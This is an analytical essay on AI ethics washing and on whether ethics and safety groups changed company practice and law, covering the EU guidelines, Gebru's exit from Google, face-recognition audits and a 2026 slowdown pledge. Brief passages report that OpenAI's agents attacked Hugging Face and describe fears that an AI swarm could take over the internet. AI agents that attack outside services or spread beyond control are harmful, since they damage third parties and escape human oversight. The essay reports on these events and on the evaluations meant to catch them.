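One of Wagner's examples was a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team who spoke on a conference panel. DeepMind had been involved in a scandal over health data on 1.6 million people, which had been shared without a legal basis. According to Wagner, she kept stressing how ethically the company behaved and blamed the British government for the data sharing. He does not quote her, so this is only his account of her reply.

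His other example was the European Commission, which planned to base ethics guidelines for AI on the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why it did not simply apply those rights to digital technology. The Commission had threatened stricter regulation without specifying what would trigger it. Wagner pointed out that if only frequent, well-publicised violations would produce a binding law, people who wanted the rights protected had a reason to violate them.

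Wagner did not reject ethics, and he accepted that many people who work on it are rigorous. He wanted any ethical framework to meet six minimum criteria:

1. People affected take part early and regularly.
2. Somebody independent oversees it.
3. Decisions come with reasons.
4. The list of values is stable, and its makers can justify it.
5. Ethics does not replace fundamental or human rights.
6. The framework explains what happens when it conflicts with the law.

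An outsider can check most of these without knowing anyone's motives.

### The European expert group

The Commission asked a group of 52 experts to write the guidelines. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, 23 came from companies such as Google, Nokia and IBM and three from lobbying associations, so industry made up half the group. Only four were experts in ethics.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces and researching autonomous weapons. The final version of April 2019 does not contain the term "red lines". Metzinger said industry members had pressed to remove it. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC attributed the deletion to the head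 of Digitaleurope, a lobbying association, who declined to comment.

Metzinger told university leaders that companies cultivate ethical debates to "delay, postpone, avoid" regulation, Times Higher Education reported. The group's timetable gives some support to his claim, because the group was also supposed to advise on legislation but interrupted those discussions in November 2018 to finish the guidelines. Even so, he called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject, though a compromise "of which I am not proud", in an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *“Ethics washing” made in Europe*.

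The group's coordinator, Smuha (2019), defended it in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, explaining that the group adopted the document by consensus, so no set of members could impose its views, and that nobody used the right to publish a dissent. On the most disputed points, the split was often not between industry and everyone else. For example, Klöver and Fanta report that a section on long-term risks, including machines that become too intelligent to control, shrank to a footnote after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw.

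Consensus is a weaker defence than it sounds, because it prevents industry from forcing a sentence into the document but makes it easier for industry to keep one out, which is what Metzinger complained about. Smuha has a better reply in the guidelines themselves, which say that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that nobody should proceed with a system in a form that allows no ethically acceptable trade-off. Metzinger therefore exaggerated when he said that nothing non-negotiable was left. But a company can accept a general statement about dignity much more easily than a ban on facial recognition.

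Smuha also denied that the guidelines were holding up legislation. Nobody had declared a moratorium on new laws, and in June 2019 the same experts recommended that the EU explore binding rules for the most serious concerns. In *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, however, Molavi Vasse'i (2019) called the guidelines a "procrastination" of effective law enforcement. Access Now, which had a staff member in the group, supported the guidelines, but only as a first step, according to its *Laying down the law on AI*.

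The Commission published a White Paper in February 2020. Two ethicists from the group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. The EU passed a binding AI law in 2024, so the guidelines did not prevent regulation. They may have delayed it by some months, though this is hard to know.

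### The MIT Media Lab

By 2017 donors had given $26 million to a joint initiative on AI ethics by MIT's Media Lab and a Harvard research centre, according to the Knight Foundation (2022). The donors included the foundation itself and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who sat on Microsoft's board. Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director, resigned in 2019 after the public learned that he had taken money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

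Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked for 14 months as a graduate researcher in Ito's ethics group, argued in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019) that the language of "ethical AI" served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. A government can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that barely affect profits, or restrict or ban its use. Companies tend to accept the first two options but not the third.

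In 2019, San Francisco and three other cities banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied, notably in Washington state, for milder laws that would require tests for bias. A milder law looks sufficient to legislators who think bias is the main problem with facial recognition. Large companies may even prefer such a law to none, since they can afford the specialists needed to comply.

Ochigame's inside evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, whose staff drafted a statement in late 2018 about a Californian bill that would expand the use of risk scores before trial. The draft listed minimum requirements for using the scores responsibly, but Ochigame and several colleagues opposed using them at all. They urged Ito to leave the Partnership, nearly two years before Access Now resigned from it. Ito wrote to a hedge fund billionaire that the Partnership "water down stuff we try to say", but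 the lab remained a member.

In January 2019 Ito met Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and the Partnership's founding co-chair. According to Ochigame, who was in the room, they discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing". Neither man responded to requests for comment.

These conversations are unusually frank, but Ochigame's account fits well-meant projects that gradually adapted to their corporate members better than a plan to deceive. Ito had written before the meeting that Suleyman originally wanted the Partnership to be "much more substantive", although both men had reason to describe their own intentions favourably.

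Ochigame also goes too far in calling AI ethics a field "conjured by a corporate lobby". ProPublica's journalists investigated COMPAS without any help from the technology companies, and Ochigame's own team reached its conclusion against risk scores while working at the lab. The Partnership later publicly opposed pretrial scores too. However, as Ochigame points out, none of its major companies sold such scores, so they had little to lose by conceding the point.

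### Ethics or power?

In 2021, both of AI Now's founders argued that ethics was the wrong way to frame the problem. Kate Crawford made this argument in an interview with MIT Technology Review, *Stop talking about AI ethics. It's time to talk about power* (2021). In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argued that AI's recent progress owed less to scientific breakthroughs than to the concentration of data and computing power, which AI Now later attacked in its 2023 programme. In her view, this concentration lets a few companies influence what university researchers study and what the public learns about AI. She compared this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and punished people who dissented.

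In a passage that Casilli, a professor in Paris, shared on a mailing list, Whittaker added that companies neutralise criticism by "funding and elevating their weakest critics", often groups that work on AI ethics. She thought that technical fixes for bias made good publicity, left elite engineers to decide what counted as bias, and excluded experts on race and political economy.

Microsoft, Google and DeepMind partly funded AI Now in its early years, according to The Intercept, yet the institute became one of the industry's harshest critics. Company money evidently does not always produce weak criticism, though AI Now has since stopped accepting such money.

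Whittaker's argument is convincing about remedies. A company could make facial recognition equally accurate for every group, and the police could then use it to identify everyone at a protest. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to governments by mapping the ways the industry interferes with regulation. The AI Accountability Lab's summary of the work draws lessons from tobacco, pharmaceuticals and oil, such as binding rules for dealings between officials and companies. Such rules would work the same way whether or not the companies meant well.

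The view that a few companies should not have so much power is itself an ethical judgement. Bietti (2020) agrees in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* that ethics washing is increasing, but warns critics not to dismiss moral philosophy along with it. In her view, they wrongly treat philosophy as a public relations strategy, as a rival to political organising, or as academic theory with little practical use. She sees ethics as a way of comparing policies. Using it does not commit anyone to self-regulation, because a philosopher can conclude that a product should be illegal.

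In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026), Harcourt, the interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, offers a different defence of ethics. He argues that people can use criticism of AI to obscure their own responsibility for the values it reflects. This is a fair point about a manager whose biased hiring decisions trained a biased program, but it has much less force when applied to the applicants the program rejects.

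### Google's external council

In late March 2019 Google announced an outside advisory council on the responsible development of AI. Its members included Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Google employees campaigned for her removal because of her opposition to transgender rights. On 4 April Google cancelled the whole council and said it would start over.

The episode is weak evidence of ethics washing in the sense of deceit. The council ended before anyone could see whether Google would follow its advice. If Google wanted a quiet endorsement, appointing someone whom so many of its own staff opposed was a poor way to get it. The employees also campaigned over who would sit on the council, and better members would not have given it more authority.

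That a company can create and abolish an ethics panel within ten days is evidence of how little independence such bodies have. Such a panel does not provide independent oversight, which is one of Wagner's criteria.

### Gebru and Mitchell leave Google

Google also had an internal Ethical AI team, led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. In November 2020 an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on large language models, or remove the Google authors' names. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that the paper had already passed internal review and that Jeff Dean, the head of research, had encouraged Gebru to think about the technology's drawbacks.

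Kacholia sent Gebru's manager a list of objections but told him he could only read it aloud to her. By Gebru's account, one objection was that the paper was too bleak, and another was that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described. She replied with six pages and asked how she could revise the paper.

Gebru then offered to take her name off the paper if Google disclosed who had reviewed it and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once her team was stable. She also emailed an internal list for women, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and calling its diversity programmes a waste of time. Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment immediately, saying that parts of the second email were not what Google expected of a manager.

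Google maintains that Gebru resigned. Dean said the paper was not good enough and its authors had not followed the approval process. Gebru says Google fired her, and she blames racism, sexism and censorship. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that by 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition supporting her.

Mitchell wrote a script to search her work email for notes about alleged discrimination, according to Simonite's sources inside Google. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her in February, saying she had removed confidential business documents. Both accounts could be true, since an employee can break security rules while collecting evidence of discrimination. Her dismissal is therefore weaker evidence about research freedom than the argument over Gebru's paper.

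Whether Gebru resigned hardly matters to the charge of ethics washing. Google had hired two prominent and outspoken researchers, which a company that only wanted to look ethical would probably have avoided. But when their work criticised a technology that helped run its search engine, executives could try to block it through a review the researchers were not allowed to see. Readers of later papers from Google's ethics researchers can't tell which other papers the review stopped, so even good work from such a team is less useful as evidence about the company.

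### What critics can do with a promise

Even a self-serving promise can give critics a standard to hold a company to. After ChatGPT's release, a Carnegie Council commentary accused OpenAI and Microsoft of violating UNESCO's principles on AI ethics, and contrasted the release with OpenAI's earlier decision to withhold a version of GPT. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges, a charge that was possible only because Anthropic had made such pledges.

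This works best when the promise is specific. Critics can tell whether a company published a test report before releasing a model, but would struggle to prove that it failed to "value fairness". The company usually writes the promise, so it can choose wording that is hard to violate, or revise it later.

### Which acts cost a company something?

Economists call an act a costly signal of commitment if only someone with that commitment would accept its cost. Suppose that delaying a risky product would cost a company $50 million in lost profit and earn it goodwill worth $20 million. A company that cares only about money would release the product, because waiting would lose it $30 million. A company willing to give up as much as $40 million to prevent the likely harm would wait. The delay therefore distinguishes the two companies. Publishing a page of principles that costs $200,000 and earns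 $5 million of goodwill would not, because both companies would do it.

| Act | What it costs | Why an uncommitted company might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing principles | Very little, unless critics can later prove a breach | Publicity |
| Funding a centre | The gift | Recruitment, useful contacts, influence over subjects |
| Accepting an outside audit with publication rights | The risk of bad findings it cannot suppress | It expects to pass, or customers insist |
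| Delaying a product | Lost sales and perhaps its lead | The product is not ready, or it fears lawsuits |

Microsoft, Facebook and Google all published ethical principles, commitments or recommended practices for AI between January and June 2018. Publishing such documents can't help anyone tell large companies apart when nearly all of them do it. Facebook's $7.5 million for the Munich institute was a more substantial act, but it equalled roughly 70 minutes of the company's 2018 revenue, which was about $56 billion.

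An audit is riskier for a company if the auditor can publish whatever it finds. METR's risk report only partly meets this condition, because the companies had to approve the non-public evidence in it. Gebru had no right to publish freely at Google. However, a company with a clean record risks less from such an audit than one with something to hide, so agreeing to it may show confidence in the product more than concern for the public.

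Delays are usually the most expensive of the four, but OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 cost it little. Pausing some work on Astra in 2026 probably cost OpenAI more, though it did so after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, when continuing might have cost even more.

The invented example also shows why the test cannot prove motives. If the product has a fault and would sell badly, a delay might cost only $10 million, and both companies would wait. If a company is about to sell shares, goodwill might be worth $60 million, and both would also wait. Outsiders see the same delay in every case and rarely know the figures.

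A company's reason for delaying a dangerous product makes no difference to the people the delay protects, but it matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the company next time. A company that waited only to protect a share sale may not wait once it has sold the shares.

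## Have these organisations changed what companies do?

A company that does what an outside organisation asked may have done it for another reason. To know whether the organisation made a difference, we would need to know what the company would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Anthropic, for example, might have published its whistleblowing policy even without the Future of Life Institute's advice to do so.

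Some kinds of evidence are better than others at showing whether these organisations changed what companies do. Researchers can show a code of ethics to some developers and not to others, though they cannot run the same experiment on whole companies. They can also compare companies named in an audit with similar companies that it left out. Drafts, emails and testimony sometimes reveal who persuaded whom. The most common evidence is a score of how well companies behave now, which is much less informative because there is usually no earlier score to compare it with.

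Comparing members of an initiative with non-members can also mislead. Suppose 8 of a partnership's 10 members test their products for bias, and only 3 of 10 similar companies outside it do. If the same 8 companies were already testing before they joined, the partnership did not cause the difference. This is a realistic possibility because companies that already behave well give up the least by joining.

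### Principles, codes and ethics staff

The early research mostly examined documents. In their 2019 review of 84 sets of principles and guidelines, Anna Jobin and colleagues found that 73 mentioned transparency. Fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy were also common. But no principle appeared in all 84, and the documents differed over what the principles meant and how to put them into practice. The review is good evidence of what organisations were willing to write by 2019, but it did not examine whether anyone acted on it.

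Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* offers indirect evidence from a survey that asked business leaders what influenced their decisions about responsible AI. The European Union's data protection law came first, named by 60 per cent of organisations, and 43 per cent named the EU's AI Act. Only 16 per cent named the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, down from 21 per cent a year earlier. These figures may understate the influence of principles, because managers have more reason to remember a law that carries fines, and some principles reach companies through laws. Still, relatively few businesses seem to work directly from a list of principles.

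In the 2018 experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, reminding people of the profession's code made no observable difference to their answers. This is stronger evidence than a document review because the experiment had a comparison group. But a code might have slower effects that a single reminder wouldn't show, for instance by giving an engineer something to cite when refusing a manager's order.

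Interview studies show more of what happens inside companies. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova and colleagues interviewed people working on responsible AI, who described unclear accountability, badly matched incentives and managers who reacted only to outside pressure. Ali and colleagues found similar problems in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). The ethics staff they interviewed struggled to get attention when everyone else was working towards a product launch. Their goals were hard to capture in the metrics companies use to judge success, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising a problem was therefore a personal risk, especially for staff from marginalised groups.

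People who are frustrated with their employer may be more willing to talk to researchers, so these interviews cannot show how common the problems are. The interviews do fit what happened to Timnit Gebru at Google. They also suggest that ethics staff and outside critics need each other, because the staff know where the faults are and the critics can make them harder for companies to ignore.

All these studies describe the industry as it used to be, and newer survey figures are mixed. Between 2024 and 2025 the share of businesses without any responsible AI policy fell from 24 to 11 per cent, according to Stanford HAI. The share that gave main responsibility for AI governance to a dedicated role rose from 14 to 17 per cent. Yet the share actively working to reduce risks to equity and fairness fell from 29 to 22 per cent, while work on inaccuracy and cybersecurity risks increased.

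The survey relied on businesses' reports about themselves and left out China, and part of the fall may reflect which businesses answered. But the figures are a reason not to treat a new policy as proof of new conduct. The ethics organisations had campaigned longest on fairness, and by this measure companies were doing less about it.

### The face-recognition audits

The clearest case of an outside study changing products is *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 audit of programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. In August 2018, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs and added two companies the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. They published the results in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*.

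| Company | Named in the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 test | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 test | Errors on everyone, 2018 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three named companies had released new versions before the second test. Their average error rate for darker-skinned women fell from 30 per cent to less than 8 per cent. The two unnamed companies averaged 27 per cent in 2018, close to the named companies' average a year earlier.

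A general trend may explain some of the named companies' improvement, but it can't plausibly explain most of it. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse starting point. But to match the named companies' average improvement of more than 22 percentage points, Amazon would have to have been wrong about roughly 54 per cent of darker-skinned women in 2017, which is worse than random guessing, and Kairos about 45 per cent.

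Five companies are a small sample, and Buolamwini and Gebru did not choose their targets at random. A named company may already have been working on a better version. Even so, the evidence is reasonably strong that the audit caused much of the improvement, or at least brought it forward. Which organisation deserves the credit is less clear. Buolamwini had founded the Algorithmic Justice League, but she did the research at MIT, and by the time it appeared Gebru worked at Microsoft, one of the companies they tested.

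Later evidence supports the claim that audits led companies to improve their products. Amazon publicly disputed the 2019 audit but updated its product afterwards. *Saving Face* (2020), a later test on photographs of celebrities, found that companies that had been audited before had smaller gaps between groups than the others. Since these were different photographs, the companies had not merely tuned their programs to the original set.

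But the same test showed that the effect could be narrow. Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps in guessing a person's sex, the task on which auditors had publicly embarrassed them. *Saving Face* raises the possibility that audits encourage companies to improve only on the tasks that auditors test. For example, a company might make its program equally good at guessing everyone's sex but leave it much worse at recognising individual Black women than other people, which could lead the police to arrest the wrong person.

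Twitter used a program to choose which part of a photograph to show in a preview, and users noticed that it seemed to prefer white faces. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), outside researchers and Twitter's own staff both confirmed the bias, and the company stopped using the program for most previews rather than just fixing its error rate. The program was unusually easy to give up because Twitter could show the whole picture instead.

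It is harder to tell what led companies to limit police use of face recognition. On 8 June 2020 IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition. Within three days Amazon had suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft had said it would not sell to US police departments until a national law governed the technology. Amazon later extended its suspension indefinitely.

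*Gender Shades* had been public for more than two years by then. The murder of George Floyd on 25 May, and the protests that followed, explain the timing much better. But the protests concerned policing as a whole, and technology companies sold the police many other products. The audits, and the campaigns that cited them, are probably part of the reason executives chose to give up facial recognition in particular. Accuracy alone can't have been the reason, at least for Microsoft, whose error rate for darker-skinned women on the audited task was already below 2 per cent.

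### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included having experts attack the companies' models to find dangers, sharing information about risks, and labelling AI-made images and sound. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments and no system for monitoring whether companies kept them.

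In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every question. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

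The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them. None met the test for helping citizens to understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the American testing institute.

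Labelling AI-made media had the highest average score, 92 per cent, but half the companies got full marks because their models produced no images or sound to label. The other eight averaged 84 per cent, which is still the best result. Six of those eight helped to steer the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a standards group that the Partnership on AI says its members' conversations inspired. If that account is right, the Partnership had a small part in the promise that companies kept best.

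The lowest average was for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief would need to copy it. The paper gives this average as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which gets zero in the text and full marks in the table. Both averages are poor, but they may partly reflect sensible secrecy, since describing a company's defences in detail helps thieves.

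Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclosed, so a low score can mean that a company broke a promise or that it kept one without publishing the evidence. A company can also earn a mark for a goal that its other practices work against. Meta earned the mark for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

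Even a perfect measure of compliance would not show that the promises changed what companies do. The seven companies that signed first scored an average of 69 per cent on compliance, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed two months later. Two extra months can hardly explain that gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to the commitments, in which case part of their score would reflect what they were already doing. They recommend that companies publish, perhaps six months after making a promise, an account of what they did because of it.

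A later comparison of seven leading models by Stanford HAI found that developers disclosed less about safety and fairness than about ability. Most published results on the same well-known ability tests, but only one model, Claude Opus 4.5, had published results on more than two of the common safety and fairness tests. The other developers may have run such tests privately, but outsiders can't compare unpublished results.

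The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose, rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition introduced harder questions and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14, so the fall overstates any drop in disclosure by companies already in the index. It still suggests that the progress of 2024 was fragile. Critics also had reason to doubt voluntary promises, since OpenAI had broken or altered several and four leading developers had weakened their commitments to pause.

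### September 2026: the executives call for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, did not ask anyone to stop training models. He wanted companies to improve them slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and for outside evaluators to confirm that it had. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
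2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its competitors did. The other leaders responded within hours. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

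Agreeing with an essay commits a company to almost nothing, as with the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. By 16 September, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) was reporting disagreement over a coordinated slowdown. The companies' later actions are better evidence of change than their agreement.

On 29 September, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on "super intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). They agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The promise of outside audits improves on 2023, when nobody arranged to check whether companies kept their word. But the accord does not commit them to slowing down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating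 ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Anthropic acted on its own commitment in October. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. It wanted evaluators who held no shares in the company they evaluated and did not depend on it for money.

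METR published its first results under the new arrangement on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. The evaluators' right to publish mattered because a company has little reason to publicise such a doubt about its own models.

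The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), showed the limits of the arrangement. METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster, which is a fair reason but hard for outsiders to check.

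METR had at least negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Readers can therefore tell roughly where the gaps are, which is more than they could tell from METR's earlier report on four companies.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the leading companies advance. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to make them formal over time. He still considered a halt neither feasible nor desirable.

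Most of this concerns inspection. It is much harder to tell whether any company is developing AI more slowly, because the attribution problem applies to the companies' own promises too. A company that releases a model in June may have held it back for three months to improve its safety, or the training may have gone wrong in March. Someone who has seen the company's internal plans could tell which. This is a good argument for embedded evaluators, provided that the company lets them publish the answer.

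### Why did they change their position?

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet. He also wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour.

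An executive's account of his motives is not proof, but the dates support it. The pause letter had been public for more than three years without leading to a slowdown, and the attack had happened only that summer. Recent events therefore explain the timing better than a long campaign does.

But Amodei's essay also draws on outside work. The phrase "pacing the frontier" links to the open letter of that name, which employees of AI companies had published in July with help from Encode. His description of OpenAI's agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" links to METR's investigation of the attack, and he named METR as an example of the evaluators he had in mind. The organisations had provided some of the words, the analysis and a practical first step by the time he wanted them, since companies can invite in outside evaluators only if somebody has already trained them. This doesn't prove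 that the organisations persuaded him.

Employees also put pressure on the companies. A few days before the essay appeared, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. A public resignation can hurt a company that competes for a small number of skilled researchers.

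Amodei says the same competition can also spread good practice. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. If he is right, safety groups may influence companies partly by changing what researchers expect from an employer. Outsiders cannot easily test his account, which also reflects well on Anthropic.

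The companies may also have acted out of self-interest. The midterm elections were 51 days away, some members of Congress wanted to stay in session to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

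A leading company may support a slowdown that preserves its lead, and a company that has fallen behind may support one that gives it time to catch up. Self-interest can explain support from almost any company, so it is difficult to test as a theory of why they agreed. It explains the form of the proposal better than it explains the agreement. Amodei wanted a coordinated slowdown that would let American companies keep their commercial advantage and would last no longer than their lead over China allowed. The promises to pause unilaterally that companies had weakened earlier in the year did not protect that advantage.

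On the night of the announcement, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick. His challenge is not quite fair, because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead without making anyone safer. But Anthropic did give evaluators access before any law required it, and METR published a finding that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid.

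## Have these organisations changed laws and government practice?

Influence on laws is easier to trace than influence on company decisions, because legislators publish drafts, amendments and votes that outsiders can often compare with an organisation's demands. An organisation was decisive if the law would probably not exist, or would look very different, without it. It was helpful if it supplied evidence, wording or pressure that others also supplied, and incidental if the outcome would have been much the same anyway. By this standard, the ethics and safety groups have usually been helpful and occasionally decisive, mostly in getting a subject onto the agenda. They have been less successful at keeping the strict parts of a proposal in the final text.

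### Impact assessments in Canada and the United States

Canada's Treasury Board, which sets rules for federal departments, issued a Directive on Automated Decision-Making a year after AI Now published its full proposal for algorithmic impact assessments. Departments had to follow the directive from April 2020. Before a department uses a program to make or support decisions about people, it answers a long questionnaire on the program's purpose, its data and the harm a mistake could do. The answers determine which of four levels the program falls under, and the department publishes the results. At the top two levels, a human must make the final decision.

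This is recognisably AI Now's idea, but without the safeguards meant to keep agencies honest. The public gets no formal chance to comment before the department commits itself, and the directive creates no new right to challenge a bad assessment. Compliance also looks uneven. In April 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University in Ontario published a register of 303 automated tools in Canadian federal bodies, when the government had posted fewer than 20 assessments. The comparison exaggerates the problem, since the directive does not cover older tools or those that play no part in decisions about individuals. Canadian officials had started drafting rules before AI Now's report came out, so the institute helped here but was not decisive.

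AI Now had far better access in New York City but achieved less. In 2017 the councilman James Vacca proposed that city agencies publish the source code of programs they used to make decisions about residents. The council instead voted to create a task force, and in 2018 the mayor appointed Meredith Whittaker to it. City officials never gave the members a full list of the programs in use. Two members, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, complained publicly in April 2019 that they could not do the job without this information. The official report that November made mostly general recommendations, and AI Now responded with a critical shadow report, *Confronting Black Boxes*. Unlike the Treasury Board, which could order departments to fill in a form, the task force had no power to compel anyone.

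Since July 2023, a later and more specific New York City law has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so nobody can tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it.

The Algorithmic Accountability Act would make large companies assess their systems. Its sponsors have reintroduced it in Congress several times since 2019, but it has never passed. In March 2024, however, the White House budget office ordered federal agencies to complete impact assessments before using AI that could affect people's rights or safety. AI Now had commented on the guidelines three months earlier, according to its list of policy briefs. The Trump administration replaced the order in 2025 but kept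 the assessment for "high-impact" uses. The assessments remain internal paperwork, which AI Now had warned against.

### Face recognition: bans and reversals

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using face recognition. Boston, Portland and more than a dozen others followed. Since 2016, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had campaigned for local laws requiring police to get elected officials' approval before buying surveillance technology, and San Francisco's ordinance combined such a rule with the ban. In its 2018 report, AI Now had called for strict regulation of face recognition and a right for communities to refuse it. Campaigners also cited the error rates from *Gender Shades*, which later led companies to improve their products.

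The ACLU and its local allies were probably decisive in several of these cities, because they brought model wording, lawyers and people to fill the council chamber. Buolamwini, Gebru and AI Now helped by giving councillors evidence for acting on this technology in particular, but that evidence could not get an ordinance through a committee by itself.

Several of the limits on police use of face recognition did not last. New Orleans banned it in December 2020 but allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022, as the city's murder rate rose. Virginia almost entirely prohibited local police from using it in 2021, then permitted it under conditions a year later. California's ban on face recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023, and the legislature did not renew it.

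Enforcement has been weak even where a ban stands. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco's police had asked other agencies to run face searches for them at least five times since the ban, and that police in Austin, Texas, had done so at least 13 times. A city can stop its police from owning the software much more easily than it can stop them from asking another force to use it. The bans have probably prevented routine use, which matters most for people who attend protests, but they depend on continued local political support.

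### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 sorted AI by its use. A program that ranked job applicants was high-risk, but a model that could write letters, code and much else had no single intended use, so the draft's requirements largely didn't apply to it. The Future of Life Institute pointed out this gap in its response to the draft that August and lobbied for more than two years to close it. The big developers wanted the duties to fall on businesses that used their models in risky ways. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in June 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system."

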